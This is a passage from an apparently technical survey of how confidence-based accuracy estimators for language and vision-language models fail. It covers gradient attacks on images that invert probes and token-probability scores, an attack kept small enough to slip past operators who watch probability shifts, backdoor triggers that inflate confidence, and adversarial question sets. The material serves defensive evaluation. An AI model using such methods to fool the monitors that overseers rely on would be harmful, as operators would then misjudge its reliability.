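The tests used three sets of questions about images. Each model was tested on 1,000 questions from each set, half of which it had answered correctly. Before the attack, the median AUROC of the seven estimators was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and question set. The attack lowered confidence on right answers and raised it on wrong ones, and the median fell to between 0 and 0.09. The AUROC fell below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 combinations of estimator, model and question set.

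This attacker needs to know which answers are right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested an attacker who guesses, treating answers with high initial confidence as right and the others as wrong. On the two estimators they tested this way, the median AUROC fell to between 0.29 and 0.44. Wrong answers still tended to get higher confidence than right ones, but much less consistently than when the attacker knew which were right.

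The attack works partly by changing probabilities that the user never sees. The answer stays the same as long as each of its tokens remains the most probable, so the probabilities of all the other tokens can change. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested the attack with a limit on how far the whole distribution could shift at each token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. With a limit of 0.2 nats, the attack kept on average 62% of its effect on the probe that reads the end of the answer, and that probe's AUROC stayed below 0.5 for every model and question set. An operator who watched only for changes in token probabilities could therefore miss much of an attack on a probe.

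### What an inverted ranking means for an accuracy estimate

An AUROC near zero means that almost every wrong answer has higher confidence than almost every right one. AC depends on the average score, which the AUROC doesn't measure.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right. In each row of the table, the model gives one confidence to all its right answers and another to all its wrong answers.

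| Case | Right answers | Wrong answers | AUROC | AC estimate | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an attack | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1 | 70% | 50% |
| Attack lowers some scores and raises others | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 | 60% | 50% |
| Attack raises every score | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | 92.5% | 50% |

Both attacks completely invert the ranking, but the first halves AC's error, while the second makes AC more than 40 points too high.

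Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested a filter that raises the same issue for ATC. It accepts answers above a confidence threshold, which they set so that 10% of the wrong answers on unaltered images passed. In the worst case, the attack pushed 84.8% of the rejected wrong answers above the threshold. If the wrong answers that had already passed stayed above it, about 86% of all wrong answers would then pass. If half of all answers were right but every right answer fell below the threshold, 43% of all answers would pass. An estimator that used this share as its accuracy estimate would be only 7 points too low, even though every answer it counted was wrong.

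For one model, the accuracy of the answers that the filter accepted fell from 74.4% to 18.2% on a question set that asks whether objects appear in the picture. Khanmohammadi and colleagues then reweighted the results to match how often each model is normally wrong. When they aimed the attack directly at the filter, the accepted answers were less accurate than all answers together for every model and question set.

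To inflate AC, an attacker would raise confidence on every image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran this upward search on all images, but their main results combine it with the downward search used for right answers, so those results don't show how far mean confidence could rise. As with image classifiers, if AC was exact before the attack and the answers stay the same, AC can overestimate accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. The four models were right on 79 to 85% of a large sample from one of the question sets, so the attack could make AC at most 15 to 21 percentage points too high there.

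### Which estimators resisted

The one estimator that stayed above 0.5 did so only narrowly, at 0.52. Khanmohammadi and colleagues explain this by splitting the AUROC into two parts. Take every pair of one right and one wrong answer, and let $w$ be the share of pairs in which the two answers are the same text, such as "yes" to two different pictures. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=w\,A_{\text{same}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{different}},$$

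where each $A$ is the share of such pairs that the estimator ranks correctly. For two identical answers to be distinguishable, their scores have to differ for some reason other than the text of the answer. The attack usually moves the two scores until their possible ranges overlap, and then reverses their order.

In the exceptional case, a probe on Molmo2-4B, the ranges overlapped for only 36% of the pairs with identical answers, so the attacker couldn't reverse most of them. Pairs with identical answers made up 52.5% of the total, enough to keep the overall AUROC just above chance. On the other two question sets, this model's ranges overlapped almost as rarely, but only 5 to 7% of the pairs had identical answers, and the AUROC fell to 0.29 and 0.25.

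Long answers gave some protection. When the models' answers were all different, the two main probes' scores under attack stayed between 0.58 and 0.62 on two models but fell to between 0.38 and 0.43 on the other two. Answer length, model size and the strength of the original signal don't explain the difference. Token probability failed on all four models.

Training the probes to withstand the attack made them less useful. On Gemma-3-12B, the lightest training gave an AUROC of 0.865 on unaltered images and 0.061 under attack. Stronger training raised the AUROC under attack to 0.385 but lowered it to 0.629 on unaltered images. No probe was both informative and robust. However, Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained only small classifiers on top of a fixed network, and they leave open whether retraining the whole model would help.

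The attacker needs the model's weights and has to compute a new change for every image, because no single pattern works on all of them. The altered images also don't work well on other models. Resaving the images as heavily compressed JPEG files reduced the range over which the attacker could move the scores by between a quarter and two thirds. An operator who runs a private model and recompresses every upload is therefore much less exposed than one who uses a public model and accepts images unchanged.

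### Backdoors

Unlike the attacks described so far, a backdoor attack involves tampering with the model itself. The attacker trains it to behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the input. Khanmohammadi and colleagues cite one such attack by Zeng and colleagues (2024), who planted a backdoor that manipulates a language model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions.

Such a backdoor could be especially hard to notice when an operator sets up an estimator, because the source data don't contain the trigger. The confidence scores look normal, calibration succeeds and ATC's threshold seems sound. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and has a mean confidence of 0.7. If the trigger appears in 30% of the new inputs and raises confidence on them to 0.99 without changing any answers, AC rises to 78.7%, almost 9 points too high. An operator who downloads weights of unknown origin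 runs this risk even if nobody can search the model for weaknesses later.

### Attacks on repeated sampling

Semantic entropy measures a model's confidence through repeated sampling. The operator groups the sampled answers that mean the same thing and computes the entropy over the groups, which is low when most answers agree in meaning. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not attack semantic entropy, and they report only a supplementary test of self-consistency, a simpler measure of agreement between samples. The three-sample method in Obadinma and Zhu's study averages the model's stated percentages, so it doesn't measure agreement between samples.

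The attack on token probability probably also works against confidence measures based on sampling when the answers are short. If the operator samples without adjusting the model's probabilities, the chance of drawing a particular answer is the product of its token probabilities. An attack that raises this product for a wrong answer makes that answer appear in more samples. If the wrong answer has a probability of 0.95, all ten of ten samples give it about 60% of the time. Even when one of the ten has a different meaning, the entropy is only 0.33 nats, compared with 2.3 if all ten had different meanings.

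For long answers, the effect is harder to predict. The same claim can be worded in many ways, so raising the probability of one exact text does not guarantee that the other samples will agree with it. To lower semantic entropy reliably, an attacker would have to make the wrong claim more probable across many wordings. This is a harder search than the one Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran, which targeted a single fixed text.

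## Question sets built from models' mistakes

Researchers build adversarial question sets from the mistakes of models or people to expose weaknesses or to keep tests hard as models improve. Many sets are public, so an attacker could send the questions to a service without knowing anything about the model behind it. A model always has low accuracy on a set built from its own mistakes. AC and ATC overestimate that accuracy only if the model was also confident when it made them, and the builders usually select only for errors.

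### How researchers build them

One way to build such a question set is to add a distracting sentence to existing passages. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) does this with SQuAD, a set of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which the answer is always a phrase from the paragraph. In one example, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the model correctly answers John Elway. When Jia and Liang add the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, the model changes its answer to Jeff Dean.

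A program drafts these sentences by swapping names, numbers and adjectives in the question for similar or opposite ones, inserting a fake answer of the same type as the real one, and turning the result into a statement. Crowdworkers correct the grammar and remove sentences that contradict the right answer. This leaves up to five sentences per question, and the attacker uses the one that produces the model's worst answer.

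People can also keep writing questions until a model fails one. *Beat the AI* (2020) studies this method for reading comprehension. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, used it on a much larger scale, with nearly 1,000 experts and a prize pool of $500,000. They tried each question on several leading models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models failed. For multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than guessing. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions, and the final exam has 2,500. One question, for example, is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

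The builder can also start with questions that already have answers and keep the ones that a model gets wrong. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, used GPT-4's responses to collect SimpleQA's short factual questions this way. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. According to Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, a question qualified if GPT-4 gave at least one wrong response. ImageNet-A is a similar collection of photographs, chosen because ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, misclassified them. TruthfulQA instead targets human mistakes, with questions about common misconceptions.

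### Selecting failures does not select for confidence

For a perfectly calibrated model, a short calculation (not taken from these papers) gives AC's error on a set of its own failures. Let $s$ be the model's confidence on a question, with mean $\bar s$ and variance $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ over the original questions. Because the model is calibrated, it fails on a question with probability $1-s$. The mean confidence of its failures is therefore

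$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s(1-s)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-s]}=\bar s-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{1-\bar s}.$$

Accuracy on the failures is zero, so AC's error equals the average confidence on them. If every confidence is 0.9, the variance is zero and AC is 90 points too high, as in the earlier example of 1,000 questions. If half the confidences are 0.95 and half are 0.55, most failures come from the less confident half and AC is 59 points too high. If a model gives confidence 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one, AC has no error. The better a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the less AC can overestimate accuracy on its failures.

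The formula applies to the answers the builder used to select the questions. If the operator asks the same model again, it may get some of the questions it failed right. Suppose the model's confidence on each question equals the share of repeated attempts it gets right. If someone keeps the questions it failed once and asks them again, AC will be exact on average, because the first failures were partly bad luck and the confidence matches the chance of success on a new attempt. AC overestimates accuracy on questions where the model confidently gives the same wrong answer every time.

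Jia and Liang's results show how many errors selection alone can add. They scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for words that overlap with the right answer. The average for sixteen models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when the attacker picked the worst distracting sentence for each question. With a random sentence, their figures give an average of 46.6. About 29 of the 39 points lost therefore came from adding a distracting sentence, and 10 came from choosing the worst one. Human readers' scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with a random sentence and to 79.5 with the worst one. Jia and Liang explain that people make occasional slips whatever they read, and choosing the worst of up to five trials picks out those slips.

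The images in ImageNet-A were selected because they caused failures, and models make many errors on them but with only moderate confidence. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (Lu, Osband and colleagues, 2022) tested ResNets of four sizes, ensembles of up to 30 ResNet-50 networks, and ResNets with an epinet, a small extra network meant to improve uncertainty estimates. Accuracy stayed below 10%, and mean confidence was between 34 and 42%. AC would therefore have overestimated accuracy by 24 to 42 points, though an operator would probably have investigated such a low estimate anyway. Each model gave wrong answers with more than 95% confidence on fewer than 5% of the images. Lu and colleagues note that the paper that introduced ImageNet-A illustrates it with wrong answers at 99% confidence, so those examples are not typical of the set.

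The same models did much worse on ImageNet-O, a collection of images that belong to none of the classes the models know. Every answer there is wrong, so AC's error equals the mean confidence, and the ResNets and ensembles were more confident on these images than on ordinary ones. AC would therefore have shown accuracy rising when it was actually zero. Lu and colleagues suggest that an ImageNet-A image still contains features of its right class, which compete with the misleading ones, whereas an ImageNet-O image has no right class and so no such features. How the images were collected may also matter, since selecting images that a classifier is confident about builds in high confidence. Calibrating the models by rescaling their outputs with settings tuned on ImageNet generally failed to help on the unusual collections, and in a few cases it made the results considerably worse.

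### Errors and confidence in reading comprehension

The difference between causing errors and causing confident errors also appears in early work on text. One of Jia and Liang's attacks adds ten words, usually gibberish, chosen by trial and error. It cut the average F1 of four models to 6.7. The search uses the model's probabilities to find words that lower the expected score over all possible answers, and it stops as soon as the model's top answer is completely wrong. It doesn't favour any particular wrong answer, so the probability may end up spread over several phrases. Confidence would then fall along with accuracy, and AC would reflect much of the drop. A fluent sentence with a single fake answer seems more likely to produce confident errors, because it gives the model one plausible phrase to choose.

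Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020), in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, measured confidence directly. Their models choose a first and a last word for the answer, and confidence is one minus the average entropy of those two choices, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They altered paragraphs from SQuAD and TriviaQA (a set of trivia questions) but left the answer intact, either replacing a quarter of the characters with lookalikes from other alphabets, replacing a quarter of the words with related words, or paraphrasing whole sentences.

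The lookalike characters caused the most errors in models trained on clean text, but they caused the most uncertainty too. After the models had trained on altered text, replacing words produced the most high-confidence errors. An attacker who wants to fool AC might therefore prefer an attack that causes fewer errors if the model makes them with high confidence. However, human readers judged that the altered words preserved the paragraph's meaning in only 65% of cases, so some confident errors may have been reasonable readings of a changed text.

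BERT, one of the first widely used language models of the current type, was less confident in its errors than an older system. Part of that difference may come from how Wu and colleagues computed confidence. For BERT they had only the probabilities of the chosen first and last words, so they divided the remaining probability evenly among all other words, which gives the highest possible entropy and therefore the lowest possible confidence. These models are also far weaker than current ones, so we can infer little from the results about how confident a modern system would be when a distracting sentence misleads it.

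### AC's error on Humanity's Last Exam

For Humanity's Last Exam, there are figures for both early and recent models. Phan and colleagues asked each model for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100%. They report accuracy and a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap between accuracy $A_m$ and mean confidence $C_m$ in each group of answers before averaging:

$$\mathrm{RMS}=\sqrt{\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,(C_m-A_m)^2}.$$

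Their results table doesn't give mean confidence, but AC's error follows approximately from the accuracy and RMS error. The average gap between confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the root mean square of the gaps, so AC's error is at most the RMS error. If confidence is at least as high as accuracy in every group, each gap lies between 0 and 1. Squaring can't increase such a gap, so AC is too high by at least $\mathrm{RMS}^2$. If some groups are underconfident, this lower limit falls by at most twice the model's accuracy, because a group's confidence can't be below its accuracy by more than that accuracy.

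The table applies these limits to five of the first models and to six that *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested on the original questions about a year later. The last column is calculated from the published figures and assumes that no groups are underconfident.

| Model | Tested by | Accuracy, % | RMS calibration error, % | AC too high by, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Phan and colleagues | 2.7 | 89 | 79–89 |
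| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Phan and colleagues | 4.1 | 84 | 71–84 |
| o1 | Phan and colleagues | 8.0 | 83 | 69–83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Phan and colleagues | 8.5 | 73 | 53–73 |
| o3-mini (high) | Phan and colleagues | 13.4 | 80 | 64–80 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Zhai and colleagues | 19.9 | 73 | 53–73 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Zhai and colleagues | 24.9 | 56 | 31–56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Zhai and colleagues | 30.0 | 55 | 30–55 |
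| GPT-5.2 | Zhai and colleagues | 33.4 | 45 | 20–45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Zhai and colleagues | 39.0 | 40 | 16–40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Zhai and colleagues | 40.4 | 56 | 31–56 |

Even without the assumption, AC would have overestimated GPT-4o's accuracy in the early results by at least 74 points. An operator would have seen an estimate of 77% or more for a model that got 2.7% of the questions right. ATC's estimate would depend on the threshold. If the threshold were 50%, a mean confidence that high would put at least 53% of the answers above it. If the threshold were close to 90%, the published figures don't set a useful limit.

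The assumption matters more for the recent models. Calibration error has no sign, so a high value can also mean that a model is underconfident. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model that is always right but states 0% confidence, which would make its calibration error 100% and AC 100 points too low. GPT-4o could not be underconfident by much because it was almost never right, but a model with 40% accuracy could be underconfident on many questions. For the recent models, the figures alone therefore don't prove that AC was too high.

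The effect of selection has weakened since the first tests. Accuracy rose from 3–13% to 20–40%, which reduces the error even if confidence stays the same. Confidence also seems to have fallen, at least for OpenAI's models. By the same calculation, GPT-4o's mean confidence was at least 82%, while GPT-5.2's was at most 78%. The comparison is approximate because Zhai and colleagues used only the questions without images and averaged over five answers per question.

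Models with similar accuracy can have different calibration errors. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got about the same share of questions right, but Gemini's calibration error was 56% and Claude's was 40%.

### The same models on other questions

A large error on a hard set doesn't prove that selection caused it, because the model might be just as overconfident elsewhere. Llama-3-8B, for instance, was heavily overconfident on TruthfulQA and StrategyQA before Obadinma and Zhu attacked it.

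Mei and colleagues compared four reasoning models from late 2024 or early 2025 on SimpleQA and four other question sets. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. All four scored above 90% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on five subjects from MMLU. Accuracy was 10 to 20 points lower on StrategyQA and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Every model scored below 40% on SimpleQA. *HalluLens* (2025) also reports accuracies below 40% on SimpleQA for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

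The models were fairly well calibrated on ARC-Challenge and MMLU and poorly calibrated on the other three sets. ARC-Challenge is an old adversarial set whose builders kept questions that two simple programs had answered wrongly. Models that answer more than 90% of those questions correctly don't share the old programs' weaknesses, and AC can't overestimate their accuracy by more than 10 points.

Across the three harder sets, most stated confidences were above 85%. If a model's mean confidence on SimpleQA was also 85%, AC would have overestimated its accuracy by more than 45 points. This is only an illustration, since the 85% comes from three sets combined. Setting up DoC on MMLU could have removed at most 10 points of this error, because overconfidence on MMLU was at most 10 points.

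For each model, Mei and colleagues correlated accuracy on the five sets with ECE. The correlation was −1 for Gemini, nearly as strong for DeepSeek and o3-mini, and −0.69 for Claude. They point out that a model whose confidence is always high will show this pattern, since its calibration error falls as its accuracy rises. But the correlation would also be −1 if confidence fell by half a point for every point of lost accuracy, and AC would then reflect half of each drop. Each correlation is also based on only five sets.

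Claude is an exception. Mei and colleagues describe it as well calibrated even where its accuracy was low. Since AC's error can't exceed ECE, AC would have been roughly right for Claude on SimpleQA, even though it failed to answer most of the questions correctly. But Claude wasn't used to build SimpleQA, so this result doesn't show what would happen on a set made from its own mistakes.

In one part of their study, Mei and colleagues ran Claude and o3-mini with low, medium and high amounts of reasoning and picked out the questions that a model answered wrongly at all three levels. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE, mean confidence and AC's error are equal. From low to high reasoning, this shared value rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, which means that more reasoning made the models more confident in answers that were still wrong. On SimpleQA as a whole, averaged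 over the two models, more reasoning raised accuracy slightly and calibration error considerably more. On GPQA, more reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8 points and calibration error fell by 5.5 points.

Mei and colleagues also tried to correct overconfidence by giving a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and asking the copy how confident it was in the answer. A neutral request slightly increased the average calibration error on SimpleQA. Asking the copy to look for flaws reduced the error, most of all for o3-mini and DeepSeek. But Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its confidence scores between 90 and 95% nearly doubled.

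On one chemistry question from GPQA, o3-mini and Claude both answered wrongly, with 95% and 90% confidence respectively. When asked to look for flaws, o3-mini lowered its confidence to 75%, or to 80% when the prompt left out its original confidence. Claude judged the wrong answer well supported and raised its confidence to 95% in both cases. An operator would therefore have to test this method on labelled questions for each model, and easy questions might not reveal the problem.

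### When the answer key is wrong

Some apparent confident errors are correct answers marked wrong because the answer key is mistaken. The model never sees the key, so these mistakes lower measured accuracy without lowering the model's confidence, which makes AC look worse than it is.

Selecting questions that a model appears to fail raises the share with wrong answer keys. In the earlier example, the model answers 1,000 questions at 90% confidence and gets 900 right. If 5% of the keys are wrong, the builder counts about 45 of those right answers as wrong and keeps 145 questions instead of 100. The model answered 31% of the kept questions correctly, although its measured accuracy on them is zero. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% in the original set to about a third in the new one. Expert review can remove many of them, but reviewers also find the hardest questions hardest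 to check.

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba audited all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 without changes, repaired 1,143, and could not establish whether the question and answer were valid for the remaining 689. Some repairs changed only the published explanation, which does not affect scoring. Questions with a repaired text or answer key make up about a quarter of the text-only exam, judging by the accuracy gains on those questions and on the full exam. The table shows how five models did on these questions. The last column is calculated from the same figures.

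| Model | Accuracy on repaired questions, before → after | RMS calibration error, before → after | Accuracy on the rest of the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14% → 52% | 63% → 28% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% → 49% | 74% → 45% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% → 50% | 59% → 27% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% → 48% | 70% → 39% | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% → 43% | 83% → 47% | 24% |

The repairs raised accuracy on the whole text-only exam by about 8 to 12 points and barely changed mean confidence, so AC's apparent error fell by about the same amount. Between 11 and 15% of the answers previously marked wrong became right, so faulty questions and keys explain only a small part of the models' apparent overconfidence. On the repaired exam, Claude Opus 4.6 had an RMS error of 32%, and by the earlier calculation AC would still be 10 to 32 points too high.

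All five models did better on the repaired questions than on the rest of the exam, by 1 point for Gemini 3 Pro and 19 points for Grok. These figures can't distinguish between two possible explanations. Many of these questions may never have been especially hard, and passed the original filter only because no model could match a wrong answer key. Or the repairs may have favoured answers that models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues used several models to generate solutions, flag suspicious questions and propose repairs, although human experts made the final decisions. If the experts sometimes accepted a wrong answer common among models, the repaired exam would count some confident errors as correct.

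One of their examples shows how hard it can be to settle on a correct answer. The question asks for the expected acceptance rate in speculative decoding, where one model proposes tokens and another accepts or rejects them, when the same model does both jobs. The original answer key gave "less than 1", because different routines on a graphics processor produce slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who tests real hardware could still defend the original answer. Revising the key would turn a model's answer of "exactly 1", given with 95% confidence, from a confident error into a confident success.

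Faulty question texts, unlike faulty answer keys, can affect confidence. When Zhai and colleagues repaired questions with errors in the text, mean confidence on them rose by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model. The models had apparently been somewhat less sure when a question was ambiguous or contradictory. But faulty questions and keys together had lowered accuracy on the repaired part of the exam by much more, 30 to 40 points.

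SimpleQA has similar problems. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports wrong answers, duplicate questions and an uneven choice of topics, and reduces the set from 4,326 questions to 1,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the new version, with 55.6 out of 100, so the questions remained difficult for leading 2025 models even with a cleaner answer key. Jia and Liang had less trouble with their distracting sentences because the paragraph already contained the right answer, and they only had to make sure that the new sentence didn't contradict it. They checked 100 of one model's failures by hand and found only one doubtful sentence.

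## Confident errors when nobody is attacking

Language models also give confident wrong answers to ordinary questions, so an accuracy estimate can be too high even when nobody has tampered with the inputs. If average confidence (AC) overestimates accuracy by 20 points on normal traffic and by 25 points during an attack, the attack added only 5 points. On hard questions, the error without an attack is often larger than any error an attacker who controls a small share of the inputs could add.

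### A model already in use

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu audited Apple's built-in language model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (August 2026). The model has about 3 billion parameters, runs on the device, and is available to app developers. They used only the public interface, as a developer would, and had the model state its confidence from 0 to 100. They gave the same questions to three open models of similar size and graded all the answers with one program.

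On about 2,900 factual questions, the Apple model's mean confidence was 98.8%, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance (AUROC 0.471). About 68% of its answers were wrong but had a stated confidence of at least 80%. These figures and the calibration error (ECE) imply an accuracy of 29 to 32%, so average confidence (AC) would have overestimated accuracy by 67 to 70 points.

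| Measure | Apple | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Ministral-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| ECE, points | 70.1 | 64.6 | 54.2 | 57.1 |
| Factual answers that were confident and wrong | 67.9% | 66.0% | 35.7% | 54.3% |
| Confident answers to questions with a false premise | 69.1% | 26.4% | 12.7% | 7.3% |

For all four models, stated confidence barely helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. The Apple model stood out mainly on the 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about a property of something that doesn't exist.

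The comparison has several weaknesses, most of which Pandey and colleagues acknowledge. The Apple model ran on a laptop and had to fit its answers into a fixed structure, while the other three ran on a hosted service. Changing how the other models sampled their answers moved their results by at most 3.5 points and left the Apple model in last place, but other differences between the two systems may still have affected the comparison. The researchers didn't record which version of the Apple model they tested. Their grader required an exact match after tidying up the text, so it may have rejected some correct answers worded differently.

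Calibration would not make such a score useful, because the confidence is almost constant. Recalibrating it on these questions would turn 99% into about 30%, and the AC estimate would then be about 30% for almost any new set of questions. An attacker could then make the estimate too high by sending harder questions, without raising the confidence.

Repeated sampling worked better. When the researchers asked each question five times and measured agreement among the answers, the AUROC was 0.75 on factual questions and 0.79 on school arithmetic. They then accepted only answers with enough agreement. On 103 factual questions, the reported percentages imply that the model got 44 right before filtering, and that the filter accepted 29 answers, 24 of them right. The filter removed most of the errors but also nearly half of the right answers. An operator who counted only the accepted answers as right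 would have estimated accuracy at 28%, when it was 43%.

### Confidence estimators for reasoning models

Reasoning models write long solutions, which give an operator more material for estimating confidence. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a benchmark of 347,496 such responses from six open models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. The researchers trained estimators on labelled answers to 10,000 questions, then tested them on different question sets in mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. The results therefore include the effect of an ordinary change in the questions.

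The table shows some of the estimators, averaged over models and question sets.

| Estimator | AUROC | ECE, points |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.603 | 27.9 |
| Classifier on internal states, one reasoning step at a time | 0.598 | 19.7 |
| Classifier on statistics of the token probabilities | 0.639 | 17.8 |
| Graph network linking the reasoning steps (GraphSAGE) | 0.659 | 15.4 |
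| Text classifier that reads the whole response (ETTIN) | 0.672 | 16.0 |
| The same classifier with a layer that models the steps (ETTIN-HGA) | 0.670 | 14.8 |

No estimator both ranked answers well and was well calibrated. The method in the last row has the best calibration and an AUROC only 0.002 below the highest, which fits poorly with the persistent trade-off between ranking and calibration that Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe. The bigger problem seems to be that the leading methods are mediocre at both. More complicated methods didn't reliably beat simpler ones, which suggests that the signals contain too little information.

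AC's error can't exceed ECE, so on average AC would be off by at most 15 points in either direction with the best-calibrated estimator and at most 28 with stated confidence. Calibration was especially poor on medical exam questions, where confidence had little relation to accuracy for nearly every method.

The researchers capped each response at 4,096 tokens, so some of the errors may be unfinished answers. They also left out repeated sampling because generating several long solutions per question takes too much compute, a problem that operators running reasoning models at scale also face.

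### Why repeated sampling misses some errors

Repeated sampling measures how much a model's answers vary, not how often they are right. Suppose an operator asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia and gets "Sydney" every time. All ten samples give one answer, so their entropy is $-1\times\log 1=0$. Ten answers of "Canberra", which is correct, would also give zero, so the operator can't tell from the entropy whether the answer is right. Now suppose the operator asks when a little-known bridge opened, and the model gives one year six times, another year twice and two further years once each. The entropy is about 1.09 nats, so the operator can see that the model's answer is uncertain.

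Drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem. If the model answers "Sydney" 99% of the time, all 50 samples in a set of 50 will match in about 61% of cases, and a single different answer would hardly lower the agreement.

Suppose an operator estimates a model's accuracy on 100 questions by sampling several answers to each and using agreement as confidence. The model gives the same right answer every time to 60 questions and the same wrong answer every time to 20. On the other 20, its most common answer appears in half of the samples and is right for 10 of the questions. Accuracy is 70%, but AC is $0.8\times 100\%+0.2\times 50\%=90\%$. The 20-point error equals the share of questions on which the model always gives the same wrong answer.

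*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) works out when high agreement does guarantee a right answer. Let $P$ be the probability of the right answer and $\beta$ that of the most common wrong one. Suppose the wrong answers are spread out enough that

$$\beta\le\frac{1-P}{L}$$

for some number $L\ge 1$. A wrong answer can then never have a probability above $1/L$, so with enough samples, any answer with more agreement than that must be right. If $L$ is 2, agreement above one half is sufficient. If $L$ is 1, as in the Sydney example, no amount of agreement is. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median $L$ was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model. That corresponds to a threshold of 67 to 75% agreement, and half of these questions would need a higher one. An operator can't calculate $L$ without knowing the right answers.

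### How often models repeat the same mistake

In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 130 prompts, sampling each model five times per prompt. The prompts covered school arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and instructions such as listing three colours in a given format. Of the 520 final answers, 421 were unanimous, and 40 of those (9.5%) were wrong. Of the 99 answers with some disagreement, 61 were wrong. Any disagreement was therefore a strong warning sign, and it caught about 60% of the errors. In the other 40%, the model gave the same wrong answer in all five samples.

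A signal that misses many errors can still give a good accuracy estimate. In the same figures, counting every unanimous answer as right would have given an estimate of 81.0%, close to the actual 80.6%, because the 40 unanimous wrong answers almost exactly cancelled out the 38 right answers that were not unanimous. ATC relies on the same kind of cancellation.

The cancellation can fail badly with another model. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested three open models on about 6,100 FinQA questions, which require calculations from company reports. He compared each model's main answer with eight further samples and called the answer confident if all eight agreed with it. The table gives the accuracy estimate an operator would get by counting confident answers as right.

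| Model | Estimate | True accuracy | Error, points | Confident answers that are wrong | Errors that are confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 70% | +12 | 23% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 68% | +4 | 20% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 60% | −24 | 15% | 13% |

A rule that works for one model can therefore greatly overestimate a second model's accuracy and greatly underestimate a third's, on nearly the same questions. ATC would adjust the threshold on source data, but it can't distinguish unanimous right answers from unanimous wrong ones.

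Wang also trained classifiers on the models' internal states. These classifiers detected errors among confident answers on FinQA with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best signal from the output alone. They lost accuracy when Wang moved them between FinQA and another set of financial questions. Similar classifiers failed under attack in the vision-language experiments, so this method may help with natural errors without protecting against those caused by attacks.

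Unanimous errors become more common as questions get harder. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), each medical question had eight candidate answers. All eight agreed on 55 to 59% of the questions in three standard sets, and 13 to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, which is much harder, they agreed on only 29% of the questions, but 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Asking again with contrary evidence in the prompt changed only 14 to 27% of the wrong unanimous answers on the standard sets, and 3 to 6% of the right ones.

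### A direct test of average agreement

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports both average agreement and accuracy, so AC's error is the difference between them. The main data come from 53 students on a computer science course, who each drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The table covers GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ding tested the Claude model separately, with 10 samples on each of 48 questions.

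| Model | Average agreement | Accuracy of the most common answer | AC too high by, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first | 79% | 58% | 21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94% | 58% | 36 |

These errors are as large as many in the attack experiments. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the answer was still wrong 48% of the time. For 28% of the questions, every student who tested GPT-4.1 got a confident wrong answer, even though the students wrote their own prompts.

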